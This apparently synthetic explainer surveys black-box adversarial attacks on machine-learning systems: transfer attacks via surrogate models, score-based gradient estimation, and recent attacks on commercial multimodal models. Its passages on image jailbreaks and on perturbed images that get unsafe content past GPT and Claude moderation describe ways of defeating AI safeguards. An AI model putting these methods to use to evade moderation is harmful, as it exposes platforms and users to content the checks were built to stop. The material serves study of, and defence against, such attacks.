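# Black-box adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems

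## What is a black-box adversarial attack, and what can the attacker know?

In a black-box adversarial attack, an attacker finds an input that a machine-learning system, called the *target model*, gets wrong. The attacker has no access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. He or she can prepare inputs, and may be able to submit some of them and observe the responses. Such an attack could get spam past a mail filter, get a banned picture past a platform's checks, or make a car's vision system misread a road sign.

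Outsiders can reach most deployed models only as black boxes. The owner keeps the parameters private and offers a web interface, an app, or nothing. What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on how much information those channels reveal.

### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of numbers, and computes a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score becomes the *label*, the model's final decision. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for fox and 0.10 for dog. The label is cat. The *margin* is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, in this case 0.50. If the margin falls below zero, the label changes. The inputs at which the decision switches from one class to another form the *decision boundary*.

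A label carries much less information than the scores it is based on. For example, a filter that blocks every picture scoring above 0.5 will block both a picture that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99. An attacker who sees only that both were blocked cannot tell which was closer to passing.

An *adversarial example* is an input changed within set limits so that the model gets it wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack, defines this formally. Given an input x with correct label y, a change δ succeeds if δ belongs to an allowed set and the model's label for x + δ differs from y. That set usually contains every δ of size at most ε (epsilon), the *perturbation budget*. The budget is meant to keep the correct label the same. Without it, the attacker could succeed trivially by replacing a photograph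 of a cat with one of a dog.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change with either the max norm (ℓ∞) or the Euclidean norm (ℓ2). The max norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, Croce and colleagues set ε at 8/255 under the max norm and 0.5 under the Euclidean norm. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, they use 4/255 under the max norm.

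The 255 comes from how computers store pictures. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest step the file can record. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps. A value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. Under the Euclidean budget, the attacker chooses how to distribute the change across the values. A budget of 0.5 allows a little over two steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the same image, or 127 steps if it is all applied to a single value.

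These budgets are conventions, and researchers have criticized them for several reasons. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms can spot nearly all the images altered that much. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) dispute the common belief that adversarial examples should be altered as little as possible, because a real attacker would rather use the whole budget to make the model confidently wrong. A pixel-style measure makes little sense for malware, where the important thing is that the altered program still does its harmful work. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget and how it was measured.

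Attacks also differ in which error the attacker wants. The attacker accepts any wrong answer in an *untargeted attack* but needs a particular one in a *targeted attack*, such as "fox" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder when there are a thousand classes. When there are only two, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong answer, as for a malware writer who needs the verdict "benign".

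### The step a black-box attacker cannot compute

With the parameters in hand, an attack can be a single line of arithmetic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known version, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J for the cost, which training reduces and which grows as the model's prediction gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each number in the input, showing how fast the cost rises as that number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so the attacker moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the cost. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in one pass.

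Such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this step shifts the output by εmn. For a CIFAR-sized input and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96m, although no single value moves by more than about 3% of its range. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a stronger neural network.

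Random noise has no comparable effect because its effects on the model's output mostly cancel out. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, and the model still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The attacker therefore has to find the right direction in which to change the input. Stronger white-box attacks (those with full access to the model) do this by repeating small gradient steps and bringing the input back within the budget after each one. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

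A black-box attacker does not know θ and so cannot compute this gradient, but there are three main alternatives. A *score-based attack* uses the numerical scores that the target returns. A *label-only attack*, also called decision-based or hard-label, uses only the target's final decisions. A *transfer attack* computes the gradient on a *surrogate model*, a different model that the attacker can fully inspect, and then tries the resulting input on the target. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still divides the field into these three families. The first two depend on *queries*, where a query is one input submitted to the target together with what the target returns. A pure transfer attack needs no queries, as in the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), where the attacker sends the target nothing while preparing the input. Many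 attacks combine these approaches, for instance by starting from a surrogate's gradient and correcting it with queries.

### Poisoning and extraction

Two other kinds of attack often appear alongside this one. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns incorrectly, whereas an adversarial example exploits a model that is already trained. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends queries to learn about the model itself, often to copy it, and does not need any particular answer to be wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies extraction as a breach of privacy and adversarial examples as a breach of integrity. Extraction can also help an attacker create adversarial examples, because a rough copy of the target makes a good surrogate.

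### What "black-box" leaves open

The term covers very different situations. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge of the system, sometimes none, and uses "gray-box" for cases between that and full knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge. The attacker knows what task the model performs, and so has a fair idea of the kind of data it was trained on, but must also know what kinds of change the model could detect. For example, adding code that never runs will not affect a malware detector that analyzes only how programs behave while running.

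*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, replaces the single term "black-box" with four separate assumptions. The table gives their levels, with an example of each.

| Assumption | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries before the final attempt | None | A malware writer with no way to reach the victim's detector |
| | Possible | An online service with rate limits, or an encrypted model on the attacker's own hardware, with no limit |
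| What comes back | Label only | A face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "mismatch" |
| | Top few scores | Google's Cloud Vision service, which has far too many labels to list them all |
| | All scores | A service with few enough classes to report every one |
| Match between the attacker's data and the target's training data | None | A target whose owner keeps the training data secret, as with GPT-4 |
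| | Partial | A target whose training data include some public datasets |
| | Complete | A target that learned from a known public dataset |
| Amount of data the attacker holds | Too little to train a useful model | A handful of face photographs taken in the target's own setting |
| | Enough | A collection that yields a surrogate nearly as accurate as the target |

Attackers can also use public pretrained models, which blur the distinction between the last two rows. Someone who downloads an image classifier may have no data but still benefit from the data its makers collected. If that data resembles the target's, the attacker in effect has closely matching data. Suya and colleagues therefore record such an attacker as having no data, but judge the match by the downloaded model's training data. Good public models are easier to find for images than in other fields, especially security, where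 there may be none to download.

The survey placed 164 attacks from 2014 to 2023 in the grid that these assumptions form, and half of the grid's 24 cells are empty. Some of the empty cells describe situations in which one would expect to find real attackers. No attack in the survey assumed plenty of data that matched the target's only partly or not at all, although anyone with an internet connection is in that position. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier could easily gather a million ordinary photographs but not the hospital's scans. For targets that return only the top few scores, as many commercial services do, the survey found only one attack designed for the purpose, and its experiments suggest that methods from cells with more attacks do not simply carry over.

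The most studied setting in the grid favors the attacker, who cannot query the target but has data that closely matches its training data, or a ready-made model trained on such data. High success rates in that setting are weak evidence of how well an attack would work if the attacker had to guess what the target was trained on. The survey ends in 2023, so later work may have filled some of the gaps in the grid.

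### One image filter, three kinds of access

The attacker's access to the system matters. For example, suppose a filter gives each picture an indecency score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5, and the attacker has a picture that scores 0.93.

Suppose first that the filter's owner sells access to the score. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial filter from Clarifai that returned such a probability to its customers. Because the filter has only two classes, this one number gives the attacker the full set of scores. If one slight change to the picture lowers the score to 0.91 and another raises it to 0.94, the attacker keeps the first and discards the second. The attacker can therefore make progress while the picture is still far from passing the filter.

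If the same filter runs behind a social platform, the attacker may see only whether a picture is posted or blocked. Scores of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.94 all come back as "blocked", so the attacker learns nothing from the small changes that produced them. Label-only attacks usually start from a picture that the filter accepts and move it towards the original while trying to keep it accepted. This requires probing the boundary between accepted and blocked pictures, and some probes will be blocked. Each of those is a *flagged query*, one that the detector classifies as unwanted. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) stresses that an accepted upload has almost no downside for the attacker, whereas a blocked one can lead to throttling, suspension or the loss of the account.

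Finally, suppose the filter runs inside a recipient's mail system and the attacker never sees its decisions. The attacker has to craft one picture using only a surrogate, then send it without testing it on the filter. Whether the picture gets through depends on how closely the surrogate's decision boundary resembles the filter's.

Ilyas and colleagues measured part of this difference by running targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier. They used a max-norm budget of 0.05, which allowed each colour value to change by at most about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale.

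| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

The label-only row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. The query counts are dated: NIST now says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that may not hold for a task this hard. Still, for one set of methods on one model, hiding the score increased the number of queries more than 200-fold but did not stop the attack.

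### Detectors and controllers

Two kinds of target matter especially outside the laboratory. One is the *learned detector*, a trained model that flags unwanted inputs, such as malware, network intrusions, spam or prohibited images. Almost any such model can produce a score, but *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that deployed malware detectors often apply a threshold and report only "malicious" or "benign". Label-only access is therefore a sensible default assumption for detectors, though the Clarifai filter is an exception. A spammer may get even less information, since a filter can drop a message without telling the sender. Unlike owners of ordinary classifiers, owners of detectors expect to be attacked. They may practise *query monitoring*, which means keeping past queries and checking them for signs of an attack in progress.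 An *adaptive attacker* knows or infers the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

A *learned controller* is a trained model that turns observations into actions, as in a robot or a vehicle. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An outsider ordinarily cannot get scores from a deployed controller and sees only its behaviour, such as a car braking or drifting to the left. This resembles label-only feedback, although a steering angle can reveal more than a yes or no, and each action changes what the controller observes next. The attacker may also be able to influence the controller's inputs only by altering its surroundings. NIST's driving examples include stop signs that a vision system read as speed-limit signs and perturbed images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

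### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on black-box attacks began with spam. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming tried to get junk mail past a statistical filter by adding random words. Without feedback, only 0.04% of the messages got through, according to his later account in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). He then added a hidden remote image that reported which messages had arrived, and used the reports to train a second filter. After 10,000 messages to one user, this produced a small set of words that could get a spam message through. He called this poisoning, but today it would be called an adversarial attack with label-only feedback. Also in 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed spam filtering on the assumption that the adversary knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*,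 called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see whether the filter labels them as spam, which is the modern label-only problem.

These early targets were mostly linear models, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would hold up better. In 2013 the designers of one nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025% of samples. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first released that same year, showed that an attacker could easily evade such detectors by following their gradients. It also described how an attacker without the parameters could use a surrogate model instead. Szegedy and colleagues independently found similar attacks while trying to understand what deep image networks had learned. They found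 that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify almost any picture, and they named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Many of these pictures also fooled a second network, even one with a different architecture or one trained on entirely different images.

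## Why can an input made to fool one model also fool another?

In a transfer attack, the attacker chooses a surrogate model that does much the same job as the target, runs a white-box attack on it until it gets the input wrong, and then submits the altered input to the target. The target's owner can't detect anything before that last step, but the attacker also gets no feedback from the target until then, so the attack works only if a change that misleads the surrogate also misleads the target.

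### A worked example

Suppose each input is three numbers and both models are linear. Each model multiplies the numbers by its own weights and adds the results to get the margin of the correct class. The surrogate's weights are (3, 1, −2) and the target's are (2, −1, −1). The attacker may change each input number by at most 0.1.

To lower the surrogate's margin, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from the first two numbers, whose weights are positive, and adds 0.1 to the third. The surrogate's margin falls by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. The same step changes the target's margin by

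2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × (−0.1) + (−1) × 0.1 = −0.2

Changing the first and third numbers lowers the target's margin by 0.3 in total. Changing the second raises it by 0.1 because the models' weights for that number have opposite signs. An attacker who knew the target's weights would have raised the second number instead and lowered the margin by 0.4.

If the target starts with a margin of 0.3, the transferred input reduces the margin to 0.1 and the decision doesn't change. The white-box step would have reduced it to −0.1 and changed the decision. With a starting margin of 0.15, both attacks would have worked. A larger perturbation budget can also make up for a poor surrogate. To overcome a margin of 0.3, the transfer attacker needs steps of just over 0.15, twice what an attacker with full access needs.

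In a neural network, the gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. The gradient changes as the input changes, so an attacker who takes many steps can end up exploiting weaknesses that only the surrogate model has.

### Where surrogates come from

Early attackers trained their own models to imitate the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues submitted artificial inputs to a target, recorded its labels, and trained a "substitute" network to reproduce them. They then built adversarial examples on the substitute. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of these examples. The attack showed that keeping a commercial model's parameters private did not protect it, although the attacker still had to query the model to train the substitute.

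The recent attacks below use public pretrained models instead, and most send the target nothing before the final attempt. Attackers who have access to scores can also use surrogates to reduce the number of queries they need.

### What makes attacks transfer better

One attack can succeed more often than another on the surrogate but less often on the target. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested many published attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and a max-norm budget of 16/255. The only surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small local patterns. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table gives average success rates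 for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | On the surrogate | On other convolutional networks | On vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Gradient relevance attack (GRA) | 97.5% | 83.3% | 63.0% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled success on the surrogate but reduced it on every other type of model. *Momentum* counters this by carrying over part of each earlier gradient:

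g ← μg + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(g)

Here α is the step size, μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient g to keep at each step, and the division gives every new gradient the same total size. Directions that recur from step to step accumulate in g, while directions that appear only once fade. Variance tuning also uses gradients at random points near the current input.

Momentum still gives a gain in this common test, and the last two methods still give larger ones. Across all 13 models in the test, which include the surrogate itself and five defended systems, plain momentum averages 38.3%. Three newer methods average 31.4%, 32.3% and 36.3%, and a fourth only ties with momentum. Two of the three lower-scoring methods refine plain repeated steps and do beat them, so they might still help when combined with momentum. Even so, a method's reported advantage may come from comparing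 it with a weak baseline, and Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies may not have compared methods fairly.

Attackers can also vary the input. Before computing each gradient, they crop, resize or otherwise transform the picture, so that the change has to work on many versions of it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a problem with doing this one crop at a time. On vision transformers, two crops that overlapped heavily gave almost unrelated gradients, because a small shift changes which pixels fall into each patch. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from K crops at every step. If a single crop's gradient has variance σ² and the crops' individual errors have average correlation ρ, the variance of the average is at most

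σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

More crops shrink the first term but not the second, so the benefit levels off, and ten crops gave most of it. Using one crop instead of ten lowered success against OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 44%. The benefit of momentum depends on the target, since removing it lowered success by 12 percentage points against GPT-6 Luna but had no effect against GPT-6 Astra.

A third approach is to attack several surrogates at once. In the worked example, suppose the attacker adds a second surrogate with weights (1, −2, −1). The average of the two is (2, −0.5, −1.5), whose signs all match the target's, so a step based on it lowers the target's margin by the full 0.4. The average corrects the first surrogate's wrong sign on the second weight only because the second surrogate does not have the same error.

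Tests on real models also suggest that the variety of surrogates matters more than their number. When Zhao and colleagues added two models of different types to a set of four similar surrogates, the success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from attacking up to seven networks that differed only in their random starting values.

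### O-Attack and commercial multimodal models

A *multimodal model*, such as recent versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini, accepts pictures along with text and replies in free text. It has no fixed list of labels, so researchers define success differently. The attacker tries to make the model respond to a source picture by describing the scene in a different one, the target picture.

The usual surrogate is CLIP, a family of public models trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture or caption into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and matching pairs get similar embeddings. The attacker alters the source picture until its embedding is close to that of the target picture.

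Most earlier attacks compared only these final embeddings. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced O-Attack, which also uses *intermediate features*, the values a network computes on the way to its output. O-Attack compares the two pictures at the last 15 layers of one CLIP model's image encoder and the last four layers of two smaller ones. It also makes the altered picture match captions of the target scene more closely and captions of the original less closely. At each of 300 steps, it works on ten random crops and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, which in effect varies the surrogates slightly. It penalizes changes that work well on some surrogates or crops and badly on others. Altering one picture takes about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

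The budget was 16/255, four times what Croce and colleagues use for ImageNet classifiers. To judge success, Nie and colleagues had the target model caption both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. A success can be partial, because the scoring instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to captions with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. For instance, after an attack that aimed to turn a toy fire engine into geese, several models described geese beside a colourful dock.

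On ten commercial models, O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. Two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, succeeded 36.2% and 44.0% of the time using the same three surrogate models. The best earlier method, M-Attack-V2, reached 65.5% using four surrogates. O-Attack's success rate ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Some targets were smaller models in their families, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

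In tests on six of the models, using intermediate features made the attack more successful. It succeeded 60.7% of the time with only the final image layer and no random switching-off, 71.2% with the earlier image layers added, and 81.4% with the random switching-off also added. The budget had an even larger effect. The full attack succeeded 67.3% of the time on these models at 12/255, but only 47.7% at 8/255.

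The altered pictures also disrupted tasks other than captioning. When Nie and colleagues asked models questions about the pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions.

The most worrying result was in content moderation. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. On average, the attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7% to 1.0%. A platform that relied on either model alone would have missed nearly all the altered pictures, though these are general-purpose models and a platform may combine them with other checks.

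Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Sometimes o3 remarked on odd visual artefacts but still described the scene the attacker wanted. Their explanation is that reasoning in text does not change the visual features the image encoder has already passed on.

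### Results on newer models

The evaluation of M-Attack-V2 and *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) both cover newer models than the O-Attack study did. *Beyond Random Starts* improves PRAFAttack, which also uses intermediate features, by training a small network to propose a good first change to each picture, so that the attack does not have to start from random noise. On six open models, 50 steps from this learned start did slightly better than 300 steps from a random one. All the figures in the table are for a budget of 16/255.

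| Target | M-Attack-V2, four CLIP surrogates | M-Attack-V2, six more varied surrogates | PRAFAttack with learned start, ImageNet pictures | PRAFAttack with learned start, ObjectNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 73% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 75% | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 72.1% | 49.6% |
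| Gemini 4 Argon | not tested | not tested | 50.7% | 36.1% |

The newer models are therefore still vulnerable, but success rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-6.1 Sol is the only target in both sets, and its rates range from 17.3% to 75%. Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs of pictures and had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the captions, while Shahgir and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from each collection and a different judge. Success also fell sharply on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The learned start's training on ImageNet cannot be the main reason, because success from a random start fell by about as much, from an average of 48.8% on the three commercial models to 30.2%.

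Reported success rates can differ widely even for the same attack on the same model. Nie and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded 42.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports 9%, although it required a caption similarity of only 0.3, which should make success easier. Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

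Smaller perturbation budgets reduce success on newer models too. Zhao and colleagues report that every attack they tested was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 4/255. On the six open models, the success rate of Shahgir and colleagues' three-surrogate attack fell from 69.0% at 16/255 to 25.4% at 8/255.

### When transfer fails

Some attacks hardly transfer, even between similar models. Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why two earlier groups had failed to transfer *image jailbreaks*, pictures designed to make a multimodal model comply with harmful requests. They distinguish changes to the input from changes to a network's *representation*, the internal values it computes from the input.

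A change to the input can affect two models in the same way even when a change to their internal values does not. Suppose one network computes two internal values, a and b, and outputs a − b. A second network stores the same values in the order b, a and subtracts the first from the second. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so any change to the input that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker changes the stored values directly, subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second, the first network's output falls by 2 and the second's rises by 2.

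Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Let a network's output be w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function. Adding the same δ to each network's representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, which generally differ.

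If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, the best internal attack on the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first. With 4,096 internal values, that is about 1.2%.

Experiments broadly agreed. The researchers trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture but different random starting values. Changes to the input images worked nearly as well on the other networks as on the one attacked. Changes to internal layers transferred little or not at all, except occasionally at the first layer. For language models, the researchers optimized 80 artificial word embeddings, which are fed directly into the model and don't correspond to real words. These usually failed on independently developed models but worked on differently fine-tuned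 versions of one Llama model, whose internal values remained closely aligned.

This account explains multimodal models less well. In many of them, a projector converts the image encoder's output into values that the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture therefore acts on the language model like an internal change, and that projectors differ too much for image jailbreaks to transfer. When they optimized the changes directly on the projector's output, the jailbreaks did transfer. However, O-Attack also works through pictures, and it transfers widely.

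The difference in goals is a likely reason. O-Attack only has to change what the picture appears to show, and the target's own image encoder and projector then pass that on as usual. An image jailbreak has to make the language model behave in a particular kind of way, and how a picture leads to that behaviour may differ between models. This comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and methods. Gupta and colleagues also note that their theory covers only a simple kind of difference between networks, and that their language-model attacks gave unstable results.

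Attacks can also fail because models rely on different parts of a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the fifth of each picture that several models treated as most important, measuring overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. The overlap was 0.10 to 0.16 between pairs of image encoders and about 0.11 between an encoder and the multimodal model LLaVA. Two fifths chosen at random would overlap by 0.11. An attacker who focuses on the regions that matter most to the surrogate may therefore alter regions that hardly matter to the target.

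Regions that match a caption of the picture overlapped more with the regions LLaVA used, with a score of 0.22. When Zhang and colleagues concentrated the changes in the caption-matched regions, untargeted attacks on the open model InternVL3 succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the best earlier method. But their stated budget of 8/255 is an average across the picture, so those regions could change by more than that. The earlier methods applied the same limit everywhere, and this difference may explain some of the gain.

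Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy instead found the important regions by covering parts of each picture and recording how an open model's descriptions changed. They used the results to direct the attack, which succeeded 64% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying it, compared with 20% for FOA-Attack. The size of the gain is uncertain because they report low success rates for earlier attacks on this model.

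### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The most direct explanation is that the models' gradients point in similar directions. In the worked example, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights is 0.76, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The surrogate's step therefore did half the damage of the best possible step. This explanation also fits the success of momentum, multiple crops and varied surrogates, which all favour directions that recur across gradients over those peculiar to one.

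Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a possible explanation for aligned gradients: models trained for the same task learn similar functions, and so respond similarly to small changes. Gupta and colleagues' proof covers the extreme case, in which two models compute the same function, so any change to the input has the same effect on both, however much their internal values differ.

Another explanation is that models learn the same features, such as textures or shapes, and that attacks exploit them. Nie and colleagues tested for shared features with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the relationships among a set of pictures. Some intermediate layers of CLIP and InternVL-3.5 were more alike than their final layers, and O-Attack got better results when it used intermediate layers. This is evidence for shared features but not proof, because the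 better results could have other causes.

The finding also fits with the failure of internal attacks. The version of CKA used here ignores rotations, so two networks can get a perfect score even if their internal values do not line up. This similarity is enough for an attack on the pixels to transfer, because each network converts the altered pixels into its own internal values. Copying an internal change from one network to another also requires those values to line up.

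Shared training data explains less. It isn't necessary, since Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples could fool a network trained on entirely different images. It also doesn't guarantee success. Wang and colleagues compared networks that all classify ImageNet pictures, and a ten-step attack with momentum on ResNet-50 fooled one convolutional network 57.9% of the time but one vision transformer only 14.5%. Similar data may still help by leading models to learn similar functions. The drop on ObjectNet's unusual pictures would fit that idea, but those pictures may also be harder to caption consistently. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right for commercial targets, because the companies do not disclose their full training data.

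## How can an attack follow a model's scores without seeing its gradients?

An attacker who can see the target's scores can alter the input, query the target again, and measure how the score changes, without relying on a surrogate's gradient. The difficulty is that this takes many queries. The methods below all assume that the target returns its true scores, although its owner can distort them.

### Measuring the gradient one number at a time

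The most direct method is *finite differences*. The attacker raises one number in the input by a small amount h and notes the score, then lowers the same number by h and notes the score again. The slope between the two results approximates one entry of the gradient:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else.

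In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this method against Inception-v3, an ImageNet image classifier. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. A 299-by-299 colour picture consists of 268,203 numbers. Estimating one full gradient takes two queries for each, or 536,406 in total, and an attack can need hundreds of steps.

ZOO therefore estimates only 128 randomly chosen entries of the gradient at each step and changes only the corresponding values. It also searches for a coarse change of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the picture, which cuts the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. For difficult pictures, it later moves to finer grids and concentrates on the regions where the change is largest so far.

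Chen and colleagues also found it essential to compare the logarithms of the scores. In one test, the network gave a picture 97% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano", the attacker's target. Doubling the piano score would hardly change the difference between the two scores, but it would change the difference between their logarithms by 0.69, which makes early progress much easier to see.

In an untargeted test on 150 ImageNet pictures, ZOO succeeded 88.9% of the time. A white-box attack succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large. ZOO's limit of 1,500 steps allowed up to 384,000 queries per picture, fewer than it would need to estimate one full gradient. The targeted attack on the bagel picture, which Chen and colleagues chose because it was hard, first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries.

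### Measuring the slope in random directions

Instead of testing one number at a time, the attacker can change all of them at once in a random direction u. For a small step σ, two queries give the slope of the score F in that direction:

[F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ u · ∇F

This single number doesn't show which parts of the input were responsible, but if the attacker multiplies it by u and averages the results over many random directions, the average approaches the gradient. If the gradient's entries are g₁, g₂ and so on, entry i of the product is uᵢ(u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + …). When the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, uᵢuⱼ averages to 0 whenever i and j differ, and uᵢ² averages to 1, so entry i averages to gᵢ.

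With n random directions, the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where uᵢ now stands for the whole i-th direction. Ilyas and colleagues took this formula from a family of methods called natural evolution strategies (NES), and drew the entries of each direction from a normal distribution.

Suppose a model has two inputs, x and y, and its margin is 2x − y, so the true gradient is (2, −1). The attacker starts at x = 1, y = 1, where the margin is 1, and uses σ = 0.1 with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

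| Direction | Margin after a step forward | Margin after a step back | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3 | (3, −3) |

The average of the last column is (2, −1), so four queries recover the gradient exactly. The result is exact because the model is linear and there are as many perpendicular directions as inputs. Finite differences also need four queries, so random directions save no queries if the attacker wants the exact gradient.

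Random directions save queries when a rough estimate of the gradient is enough. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, two for each of 25 directions, in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The estimate is a combination of those 25 directions, so it misses nearly all of the true gradient. When the number of directions n is much smaller than the number of dimensions D, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/D), which here is 0.01. In a linear model, a step along the estimate would then lower the margin by only about 1% as much as a step of the same size along the true gradient.

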